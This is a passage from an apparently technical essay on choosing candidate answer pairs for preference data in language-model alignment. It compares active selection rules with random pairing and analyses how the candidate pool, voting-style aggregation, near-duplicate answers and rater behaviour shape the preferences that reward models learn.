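This can save many labels. Zhao and Jun analyse an artificial problem in which each pair tests one of $D$ attributes, and every attribute has weight 1 except one, which has a small weight $\varepsilon$. The number of labels needed grows like $D/\varepsilon^2$ for a rule that uses only width and like $D + 1/\varepsilon^2$ for their rule. With ten attributes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 1,000 and 110, leaving out constants and logarithms. The width rule spreads its labels evenly, though nine of the ten attributes need only a few. The proofs assume that all raters share one set of weights and that no pair is exactly tied.

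Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024; not the *RLCD* team) also found near-ties useful for training a chatbot. The team drew eight answers per prompt from a version of Llama-3-8B that had been through one round of DPO, and used the model's own implicit scores to predict the gap between answers. A reward model then labeled the pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps worked better than training on random pairs, which worked better than training on the pairs with the largest gaps.

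They suggest that the model had already learned what it could from the large-gap pairs. However, the implicit scores predicted the right winner in about 55% of the small-gap pairs and only 61–63% of the large-gap ones. A "small gap" in this experiment therefore means that the model could hardly tell the answers apart, not that they were equally good. Experiments published in 2026 have not confirmed that choosing near-ties works in general, and the most extensive of them suggests the opposite.

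### Representative and different

A developer can also choose a pair without any reward model. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, pick answers that are typical of the pool but unlike each other. Their method, AEPO, scores each possible pair of answers $a$ and $b$ as

$$\text{rep}(a) + \text{rep}(b) - \lambda\,\text{sim}(a,b), \qquad \text{rep}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y \neq a} \text{sim}(a,y),$$

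where $N$ is the size of the pool, sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets how much difference counts. The first part is meant to measure quality, since an answer that resembles many others is less likely to be a fluke.

Suppose a pool has nine secular replies and one religious reply. Any two secular replies have a similarity of 0.8, and the religious reply has a similarity of 0.6 to each secular reply. The representativeness is 0.70 for a secular reply and 0.54 for the religious one. With $\lambda = 1$, two secular replies score $1.40 - 0.8 = 0.60$ and a mixed pair scores $1.24 - 0.6 = 0.64$, so raters see the mixed pair. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the secular pair scores higher, at 1.00 against 0.94.

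So the rule can select a rare reply, but it doesn't distinguish a rare view from a bad answer. If the tenth reply were broken, with a similarity of 0.3 to the others, a pair containing it would score 0.64 at $\lambda = 1$, against 0.54 for two secular replies. At any $\lambda$ above 0.8, the rule selects a pair containing the religious reply in the first pool and one containing the broken reply in the second.

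Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO on 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one reward model to label the pairs and others to judge the results. On the AlpacaFarm prompts, a model trained on random pairs beat the untrained model about 57–58% of the time. AEPO with $\lambda = 1$ raised this win rate to 60.3%. With $\lambda = 0$, which picks the two most typical answers however alike they are, the win rate fell to 55.3%, below that of random pairs. The order was the same under a second judge model, but the gain from $\lambda = 1$ over random pairs was smaller, at about one point.

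Another method, labelling all 128 answers and keeping the best and the worst, reached 67.3% but took 64 times as many labels. With fewer prompts, to keep the number of labels equal, it reached only 52.9%, so labelling a few answers to each of many prompts worked better than fully ranking the answers to a few prompts.

### Nine rules on one pool

Melikidze and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of selection rules. Their pool contained answers to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models in 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each answer, they gave the model a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. They used each rule to build a dataset with one pair per prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it twice, once as a chatbot with DPO and once as a reward model.

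The table shows the gains over the untrained model, which averaged 0.506 on four chatbot benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The gap is the average difference between the judge's 1-to-5 scores for the winner and the loser.

| Rule | Answers to score per prompt | Average gap | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four random answers against another of the four | 4 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
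| Best against worst of the pool, by the judge's scores | 30 | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Larger Qwen model against smaller | 0 | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For chatbots, the four rules with the largest gaps did best and the three with the smallest gaps did worst. DTS and MaxMinLCB picked strong answers, as designed, and both answers in their pairs averaged more than 4.5 out of 5. But comparing two excellent answers gave DPO little to learn from. InfoMax mostly picked answers by small, old models, whose quality was the hardest to predict. These results fit the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which inspired the two new rules.

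Reward models benefited less from large quality gaps. Random pairs worked nearly as well as pairs chosen by the best rules. Melikidze and colleagues take this as a sign that variety matters more than a quality gap when training reward models.

The paper's headline claim, that active selection can match or beat older methods with one-sixth of the data, applies to chatbots. They did better after training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than after training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match a full dataset without active selection, a reduction of about a third. Selection doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate the answers, which took an estimated 600 GPU hours for the whole pool, compared with 32 for the selection itself.

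### How solid are the gains?

The chatbot result looks robust. Scores rise much more on AlpacaEval 2 than on the other three benchmarks, so it dominates the averages, but DRTS still gained an average of 0.083 on the other three, compared with 0.036 for random pairs. Both new rules also beat random pairs on three other collections of prompts.

The reward-model result is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 0.277 on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB gained 0.282, almost exactly the 0.278 that random pairs gained in the main comparison. Their chatbot gains also fell slightly, to 0.114 and 0.101. Tuning may explain part of the difference between the active rules and random sampling. The researchers tried several settings for each active rule and kept those that did best on the benchmarks they report, while random sampling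 has no such settings. On one of the other prompt collections, random pairs produced a better reward model than DRTS.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. None of the nine rules simply pairs the answers with the highest and lowest estimated scores. The frozen model under the heads was already a strong reward model, so such a rule might have worked as well as DRTS and DeltaUCB. The rule that used the judge's scores for all 30 answers did not use uncertainty, and it performed nearly as well as both.

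Qwen3-235B, rather than people, labelled all of these pairs, and it also wrote some of the answers in the pool. It rated each answer separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues found that its choices matched the existing UltraFeedback labels 76.7% of the time, and matched human judgments on another set 62.7% of the time. They present the judge as a way to compare selection rules cheaply, which is reasonable, but a judge that always applies the same four standards can't show how a rule performs when raters want different things.

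### When random pairs did just as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new candidates as it learns, and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by one active rule. The rule first picks the prompts on which the model is least sure what to write, measured by how improbable its own answers are. From the answers to those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit score.

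They combined three of the models with four judges on prompts about harmlessness and ran each combination three times. Each judge labelled the training pairs and then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The active rule had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations, and random selection in the other six. With GPT-5-mini, probably the most capable of the four judges, random selection was ahead on all three models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Active selection also showed no clear benefit for the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, when judges from the GPT-5 family rated its answers to UltraFeedback prompts.

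The active rule did seem to protect some models from breaking down. With two weaker judges, Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 and 12.4 points under random selection, but barely changed under the active rule. The judges' win rates didn't reflect this drop. In one Gemma-2B example, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the judge still preferred the trained model's answers more than 70% of the time.

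This benefit may come from very few runs. One collapsed run and two nearly normal ones would produce a mean loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs. The other figure for Gemma-2B and one for Llama-3.2-3B have a similar pattern, although Oh and colleagues single out Gemma-2B. If three of the 72 harmlessness runs collapsed, there would be about a 12% probability that all three were among the 36 with random selection by chance alone. None of the models collapsed with the two stronger judges.

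Selection was also slow. Each cycle of writing answers, choosing pairs and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. This delay matters a lot when a reward model supplies the labels almost instantly. It matters less when people do the labeling, since a few minutes of computing may cost less than paying them to read the answers.

### Why the two results differ

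Despite their titles, the papers partly agree. In the comparison of nine rules, the three from dueling-bandit research also failed to beat random pairs for chatbots. The successful rules worked by finding pairs with large gaps in quality. That doesn't explain why the rule Oh and colleagues tested failed, since it also looks for large gaps.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
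| Who wrote the candidates | 30 models of very different sizes | the model in training |
| What the rule chooses | one pair for every prompt | some of the prompts, then pairs |
| Where the predicted scores come from | heads on a strong reward model | the model in training |
| Training | DPO on a finished dataset | DPO on new candidates throughout |
| Main measure | benchmarks | win rate, by the judge that gave the labels |

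The pool of models is probably part of the answer. A random pair from the 30 models differs by a full point on the five-point scale, and the best and worst answers differ by 3.3. Answers that one model writes to the same prompt are probably much closer in quality, so a selection rule has fewer large gaps to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues' tests of smaller pools with DRTS support this. Using only the 15 largest models made the trained chatbot substantially worse, while using the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30.

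The source of the scores may matter just as much. Yang and colleagues found that even when a model's implicit scores for two responses were far apart, the higher-scored response was the right winner less than two-thirds of the time. A rule that picks the largest implicit gaps therefore selects pairs about which the model is confident, but these don't reliably differ much in quality. Such pairs did worse than random ones in the 2024 experiment. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, and other rules might have done better on the same candidates.

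The training method also matters. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best, but random pairs did much better than they had with DPO if there were enough of them.

Selecting pairs can still help when the candidates come from the model in training. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems with checkable answers, using correct labels. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, one model's accuracy rose over four rounds from 23.5% to 34.6% with random pairs, and to 39.4% with a rule that combined uncertainty about the answer with confidence about the preference. On a harder set, the same rule was no better than random after the first round. One model's attempts at a maths problem can be right or wrong, so they can differ a lot in quality, which fits the explanation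 based on gaps.

Together, these differences could explain the conflict, but nobody has tested them separately. The most direct test would compare DeltaUCB with random selection on answers from one model, then on answers from many models, using the same reward model to score them all. For now, choosing pairs with large gaps looks worthwhile for training a chatbot with DPO on a varied pool. There is little evidence that it helps when the candidates come from a single model and the task has no right answer.

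### Large gaps drown out other preferences

Selecting pairs with large gaps in quality can make it harder to find out what different people want. Suppose one reply to the grief prompt is religious and well written, the other is secular and broken, and the difference in quality adds 5 to the first reply's score. The religious reply will be chosen by 99.8% of raters who put a weight of 1 on religion, and by 98.2% of those who put a weight of −1 on it. A developer would need many labels to notice the difference. If both replies were equally good, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second would choose the religious one.

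Fisher information measures this loss. When the religion weight is near zero, one label on the pair of equal quality carries information of 0.25 about that weight. With a quality gap of 5, a label carries only 0.0066, so the developer needs about 38 times as many labels for the same precision. DRTS and DeltaUCB select for large quality gaps. InfoMax and the near-tie rules would lose less information, but they don't select for differences in values either. AEPO comes closest, and then only where embeddings happen to capture the difference.

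A developer who wants both kinds of evidence could split the budget between pairs with a large quality gap, to teach general quality, and pairs of similar quality that differ in a contested attribute.

### Answers missing from the pool

A selection rule can only choose from the replies that models have written. Suppose a pool contains one reply to the grief prompt from each of 30 models, and each model writes a religious reply 5% of the time. A random pair would include a religious reply in about 10% of cases. A rule that always picked a religious reply when the pool had one would raise this to 79%, because 21% of pools would contain none.

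A good rule can therefore make much better use of a varied pool, but the pool must be varied to begin with. ActiveUltraFeedback varies the answers somewhat by instructing models to be helpful, truthful or honest, but it doesn't instruct them to express different values. Even when a pool contains a religious reply, a rule that selects the best and worst answers will include it only if its estimated score is near the top or bottom.

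### Certain of a tie

A reward model can also be confident about a pair on which people strongly disagree. Suppose half of raters have a weight of 3 on religion and half have −3. If two replies differ only in whether they are religious, about 95% of the first group choose the religious reply and about 95% of the second choose the secular one, so raters split 50–50 overall.

After 1,000 labels, a single reward model will estimate the religion weight at about 0, with a standard error of 0.06. The twenty heads of an ensemble will mostly agree on this estimate. There will seem to be nothing left to learn about the weight, so InfoMax will select other pairs. A population that didn't care about religion at all would produce the same estimate with the same confidence.

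Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain. Ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty. A reward model that treats all raters as one person counts their disagreement as aleatoric, along with carelessness and indifference, though much of that disagreement would be predictable if the model were given each rater's identity.

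Zhao and Jun's rule has a different problem with such a pair. The estimated gap stays near zero, so its range always includes zero and labeling continues. They exclude exact ties by assumption, which is natural for their goal of naming the winner, since a tied pair has none. But the developer would keep paying for labels and learn only that the vote is even.

The developer could tell a divided population from an indifferent one, without collecting more labels, by following the same raters across prompts, as suggested earlier. Suppose the developer asks 500 people about two such pairs each, instead of 1,000 people about one. If the raters have firm preferences like those above, about 90% will take the same side both times ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), compared with 50% if they are indifferent.

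This suggests selecting pairs that raters are likely to disagree about. The developer fits weights for each rater or group and estimates the covariance matrix $V$ of those weights, which was introduced in the discussion of diversity. They then look for pairs with a high value of $\Delta\phi^\top V\,\Delta\phi$, the variance in the score gap across raters. For the religious and secular replies, this is 9 in the divided population and 0 in the indifferent one, although the average gap is 0 in both. Research on active selection does consider differences between raters. For example, Zhao and Jun cite a method by Liu and colleagues that takes account of raters' expertise. But modelling raters' reliability serves a different purpose from modelling their preferences.

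A rule based on $V$ needs initial labels from raters who have each judged several pairs. Community Alignment could supply these, since its typical rater judged dozens of sets and many of its prompts have several raters. The estimate of $V$ would still cover only attributes that vary in the existing pairs, so the rule would not favor a pair for differing in anything else.

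## How the choice of candidates shapes the preferences recorded

When a developer adds answers to a pool, raters compare the existing answers with the new ones. This can change which answer ranks highest, even if no rater changes their mind.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the grief prompt, and 55 prefer the secular one (S) while 45 prefer the traditional, religious one (T). The developer then adds T2, a slightly worse copy of T that everyone ranks just below it. Now 55 people rank the replies S, T, T2, and 45 rank them T, T2, S. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a reply one point each time a voter ranks another reply below it.

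| Reply | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| T | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| T2 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Without T2, S wins 55 points to 45. With T2, T wins 145 to 110, because all 100 people rank T above T2 but only 55 rank S above T2.

Whether T overtakes S depends on how many people notice that the copy, T2, is worse. With one copy, T overtakes S only if more than 65% of people prefer T to T2. If 60% do, T needs three such copies to overtake S. If the copy is perfect, people would choose it over T half the time, and S stays ahead.

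A pool of default responses isn't neutral either, because the mix of replies determines how much weight each comparison gets. Widening the pool changes those weights but doesn't remove them. If a pool has nine secular replies that everyone ranks in the same order, plus one religious reply that 60% of people prefer to any of the nine, the religious reply wins 60% of its comparisons. The best secular reply wins 93%, because it always beats the other eight and beats the religious one 40% of the time.

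### When a reward model counts like Borda

Developers rarely add up Borda points, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model can amount to the same thing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain when this happens. Suppose that the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and that the model can give every answer any score it likes. If $D(z)$ is how often answer $z$ appears as a candidate, the best-fitting scores satisfy

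$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

for every answer $y$. The left side is the answer's average win rate, which is its Borda score on a different scale. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. This holds even if raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and it shows where the candidates come in: $D$ is part of the score.

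In the example with T2, if each pair gets the same number of labels, T's fitted score is about 0.53 higher than S's, so the model predicts that 63% of people prefer T to S, when only 45% do. No scores could fit the data exactly, because people treat T and T2 alike when comparing them with S but unanimously prefer T to T2.

Real reward models only approximate this. They are trained on few of the possible pairs, and they use the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model with linear scores can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

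Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Under the ideal conditions above, this turns Borda counting into the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. S would then win, since a majority prefers it to both T and T2. But the data would no longer show that 45% of people wanted a religious reply.

### Making the fit robust to copies

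Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, ask for a fitting method that near-duplicates can't upset. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding an answer within $\epsilon$ of an existing one has two results:

- the original and the copy get rewards within $\delta$ of each other;
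- the reward of every answer already in the pool changes by at most $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the labels match the population's true preferences both before and after the copy is added, so it concerns only the effect of the copy, not chance variation in the labels.

Standard Bradley–Terry fitting, with the usual penalty on large scores, fails this test even for exact copies. The proof uses three groups of raters whose majority preferences form a cycle. The same three orderings appear in their later experiment on descriptions of Paris, which makes them easier to picture:

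- 40% like romance best, then art, then food;
- 30% like food best, then romance, then art;
- 30% like art best, then food, then romance.

In the proof, romance beats art 64% of the time, art beats food 64% of the time, and food beats romance 55% of the time, so romance has the highest Borda score. If the developer adds a copy of the food answer, art moves into first place, because the copy is another opponent that art usually beats and romance usually loses to.

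Their remedy is to give each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space, such as embeddings, and an answer's weight $w$ is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The new method chooses scores that minimise

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2,$$

where $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of labels that favor $x$ over $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large scores. For answers on a line from 0 to 1, candidates at the two ends have a weight of 0.5 each. Adding a near-copy at 0.98 gives weights of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, so the two neighbours together count about as much as the original did alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if raters' scores change smoothly with distance in the space.

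In the Paris experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played the three kinds of raters. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions focused on food, art or romance. The other also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food ones. Adding these changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard fitting. The averages stayed roughly the same with weighted fitting.

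This confirms that the problem can occur outside the proof, but not that it is common. The researchers designed the population to have a cycle and instructed the model to focus on one topic at a time. They say that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so sharply by topic.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the Borda example above, because it assumes that raters can hardly tell near-copies apart, and in that example everyone prefers T to T2. If S has a weight of 0.5 and T and T2 have 0.25 each, the weighted win rate (counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win) is 52.5% for S and 60% for T, so T still comes first.

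The weights can also hide differences that matter. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide which answers count as close. In the earlier friend-or-prayer example, the method would use the embeddings to treat the religious and secular replies as closer to duplicates of each other than two replies that give different secular advice.

### The other answers in the set

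So far, we have assumed that each person's ranking is fixed, but experiments on consumer choice suggest that the options on offer can change which one a person prefers.

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) describes three such effects. Adding an option that is slightly worse than B in every respect can make B more popular relative to A (the attraction effect). Adding an extreme option can make B look like a sensible middle choice (the compromise effect). Adding an option similar to B can take choices away from B (the similarity effect). In the standard test of the attraction effect, one group chooses between two comparable products, and another group chooses among those two and a third that is worse than one of them but not the other. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applies this test to language models.

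These effects vary in strength. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites experiments with people in which the attraction effect disappears or reverses depending on where the extra option lies, and reports a similar dependence when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job applicants. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect, so LLM judges can be affected too. The effects might be weaker for chatbot answers, because paragraphs of advice are harder to compare than product features or job qualifications.

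The compromise effect suggests another reason why scores clustered around the midpoint in the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues. Each set included a balanced answer between two opposing ones, which should favor the compromise. Showing the balanced answer with only one of the opposing answers would test this.

Asking raters for a single favorite can distort the recorded preferences even without any psychological effect. Suppose 200 raters see two equally good secular replies and one religious reply. Of these raters, 110 want a secular reply and split evenly between the two, and 90 pick the religious one. Suppose the developer then pairs each chosen reply with the ones it beat, as in the DPO experiment on candidates written together. The 55 raters who chose the second secular reply contribute no comparison between the other two, so the religious reply has 90 wins and 55 losses against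 the first secular reply. It appears to win 62% of the time, though 55% of raters prefer a secular reply.

Here a copy hurts the response it duplicates, whereas in the Borda example T2 helped T. Full rankings avoid this distortion but not the Borda one. A developer can check for both by showing some raters only the key pair and others the same pair among different alternatives.

### Do raters stand by their choices?

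A more radical objection is that raters have no settled preferences to record. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and many justified the swapped response using details that appeared only in it.

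Wu argues that people construct preferences while answering rather than reporting ones they already have. But participants could miss a swap without having chosen at random, because the explanation page showed only one response, with no A or B label, and they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. They also agreed with the original dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces but 33–50% when the swap concerned their moral or political attitudes. Preferences about values may therefore be firmer than most of those in a typical dataset. Asking the same person to judge the same pair a week later would test more directly whether preferences are stable.

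If people can explain a choice they didn't make, the reason a rater gives may not be what decided the choice, so a developer should check it with contrast pairs.

Wu also shows how unstable labels affect a reward model. When 10% of the labels were flipped at random, the model's accuracy in predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would probably not notice. When half were flipped, the labels contained no information, but the model's scores tended to rise or fall with response length, more closely than when the labels were clean. A dataset whose candidates give raters little reason to prefer one over another could plausibly have a similar effect.

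Even stable choices may not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that both choose answer $b$ over $a$ two-thirds of the time. In the first, everyone mildly prefers $b$. In one version of the second, half of the raters choose $b$ 99% of the time and the other half choose it 34% of the time. The average score gap between the answers is 0.69 in the first population and about 1.98 in the second.

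### Caricatures of other people's views

A model asked for a religious reply may write what it associates with religious people, which isn't necessarily what they would want to read. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who warn in its title that language models used in place of human participants can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups". The reply that announced its own values to the procrastinating user and the one that argued insistently against eating beef are consistent with this.

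A caricatured reply would usually make a view look less popular than it is. Suppose 30% of people prefer a thoughtful religious reply to a secular one, but only 10% prefer a preachy one. The estimated weight on religion is $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ with the first reply and $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ with the second. A preachy reply that does well anyway is good evidence of demand for something religious, but one that does badly shows little more than that people dislike that reply.

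People who hold a view can check whether the model's reply expresses it as they would. One reviewer isn't enough, because people who share a religion or a political outlook also disagree with each other. If 16 of 20 reviewers approve, the approval rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. It also helps to mix in replies written by members of the group, without telling the reviewers which are which. If reviewers approve of 80% of the model's replies and 85% of the human ones, the model probably isn't seriously caricaturing the view. These reviewers should judge whether the reply is faithful, and a separate sample of raters should decide whether they prefer it.

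### Badly written minority views

A reply can represent a view fairly and still be poor. A model has probably had less practice writing traditional replies than its usual secular ones, so the traditional ones may be vaguer or more awkward.

Suppose half of raters put a weight of 1 on religion and half put −1. If a religious reply and a secular one are equally well written, 73% of the first group and 27% of the second choose the religious one, or 50% overall. If poor writing lowers the religious reply's score by 1 for everyone, these shares fall to 50% and 12%, or 31% overall. The developer would conclude that people lean secular, although the average weight on religion is zero.

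The developer therefore needs to match the replies for quality, but secular raters may call a religious reply unhelpful because it is religious. The developer can write a good and a poor version of each view, like the four versions used to separate warmth from length. Comparing two religious versions measures quality without bringing in a preference for or against religion, especially if the raters are religious themselves. The developer can then pair religious and secular replies of similar quality. Scoring all the replies with an existing reward model would be cheaper, but that model may have the same lean the developer is trying to correct.

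### What if raters pick the familiar answer anyway?

Many people in the five-country survey chose the default response even though the alternatives were shown beside it. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, may explain some of these choices, and adding candidates doesn't remove it.

The size of the bias suggests it matters mainly for weak preferences. In the HelpSteer test described earlier, a large difference in typicality changed the log odds of a higher rating by about 0.81. If the same effect applied to choices, a rater with a weight of 3 on religion would choose a less typical religious reply 90% of the time instead of 95%. A rater with a weight of 0.5 would choose it 42% of the time instead of 62%.

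A developer can reduce the problem by having one model rewrite all the candidates in the same plain style, as long as the rewriting doesn't also remove the values they express. A preference for the familiar isn't always a mistake, since someone who is grieving may want a reply because it is conventional.

### Who decides which values to include

The person who writes the prompt strongly influences which preferences the data can show, as Zhang and colleagues did when they picked the value dimensions for their survey. If the prompt asks only for "diverse values", the range of values in the responses depends on the model's training.

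Every method of choosing candidates also selects values. Sampling a model's default answers does so without stating the selection. A published prompt at least lets other people see what it asks for and object to what it leaves out. Clone-robust weighting also depends on value judgments, because someone must choose the space of possible answers and decide that each region deserves weight in proportion to its size.

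Developers can roughly estimate how many kinds of reply one prompt misses by having two teams with different backgrounds list the kinds separately. If each team lists 20 and 10 appear on both lists, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of about $20 \times 20 / 10 = 40$ kinds, of which the teams have found 30. If the teams share blind spots, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.

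### Defaults, opt-outs and write-ins

The simplest safeguard is to include the default response in every candidate set, as Community Alignment does on the first turn. Developers can then see how often people prefer an alternative. They can also estimate how a religious reply from one set would do against a humorous reply from another set for the same prompt, because both were compared with the same default.

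The drawback is that the default usually favors one side. If the set already has a secular reply, adding a secular default gives that side two replies, with all the effects of near-copies described above. A developer could vary the other candidates so that only some sets contain a reply similar to the default.

An option such as "none of these" lets a rater reject the whole set. In a model of the choice, this option gets its own score $r_0$, and with four replies the chance that a rater picks it is

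$$\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r_i}}.$$

Suppose raters choose among four replies and a "none" option, with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores. A rater who scores every reply the same as "none" picks "none" 20% of the time, while a rater who scores every reply 2 points lower than "none" picks it 65% of the time. Pairwise choices between replies can't distinguish these two raters, because those choices depend only on the differences between the replies' scores.

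People probably use options like "none of these" too little, as voters did in a Pew Research Center experiment when they could name an unlisted issue. A high rejection rate therefore means the set is missing something important, but a low rate doesn't mean the set is complete. Incentives can distort the rate too. If "none of these" is the fastest way to finish, tired raters will overuse it, and if it requires a written explanation, they will avoid it.

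Write-ins provide more information because the rater describes what was missing. Even a few can reveal a preference. If 30% of raters want a religious reply and one in ten of those describes it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 raters will do so. But the developer would expect only about three such write-ins, likely from the raters who are most motivated or most comfortable with writing, so the number of write-ins is a poor measure of how common the preference is. To measure that, the developer has to turn the suggestion into a candidate and show it to other people.

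### Do 21 categories cover human preferences?

These details matter for interpreting claims about preference data. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in people's preferences, and later that they cover over 90% of "all real human preferences".

The researchers started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Removing ties, non-English conversations and multi-turn conversations left 18,319 comparisons. They gave GPT-4o both answers and the person's choice, and had it infer the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct labels, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy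 (29%) and conciseness (15%).

These categories describe what decided people's choices between the answers they saw. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that clarity and accuracy dominate partly because the models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones and many of the questions were technical. If both answers are secular, no one's choice between them can be attributed to religion. GPT-4o was also asked for "stylistic" reasons, which steers it away from values even when the answers differ in them.

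The 1% threshold also removes rare preferences. Suppose religion matters on 5% of prompts, and 9.5% of the pairs for those prompts contain one religious and one secular reply, as in the first example of this kind. Then religion could decide at most 0.475% of comparisons, or about 87 of the 18,319, which is below the threshold.

It isn't clear what the 89% is a percentage of. The paper's tables assign only 2,752 of the 4,469 labels to the 21 categories, which is 62%. The higher figure is probably a percentage of all the times GPT-4o used a label, which gives common labels more weight. Either way, one would look for unusual preferences among the many rare labels outside the 21 categories.

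The figure of over 90% comes from a separate test with 50 people. For each of 20 comparisons, they saw which answer most people supposedly preferred and ticked any reasons that seemed to explain it. Five of the six options were reasons generated by GPT-4o, and the sixth was "other reason(s)", which they selected 8.35% of the time. But they were explaining someone else's choice, and the choice-blindness results suggest that people are good at finding reasons for choices that aren't theirs. Also, a similar share of voters (8%) went outside Pew's list, but an open question showed that the list had missed far more.

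The categories are still useful for describing and adjusting style. When the researchers trained a model on comparisons labelled "concise", its answers became about 60% shorter. A fairer test of the larger claim would drop the word "stylistic" from the instructions and apply the same method to Community Alignment, where the candidates differ more in values and many raters gave their own reasons. The claim would be much more convincing if the same 21 categories still covered nearly everything.
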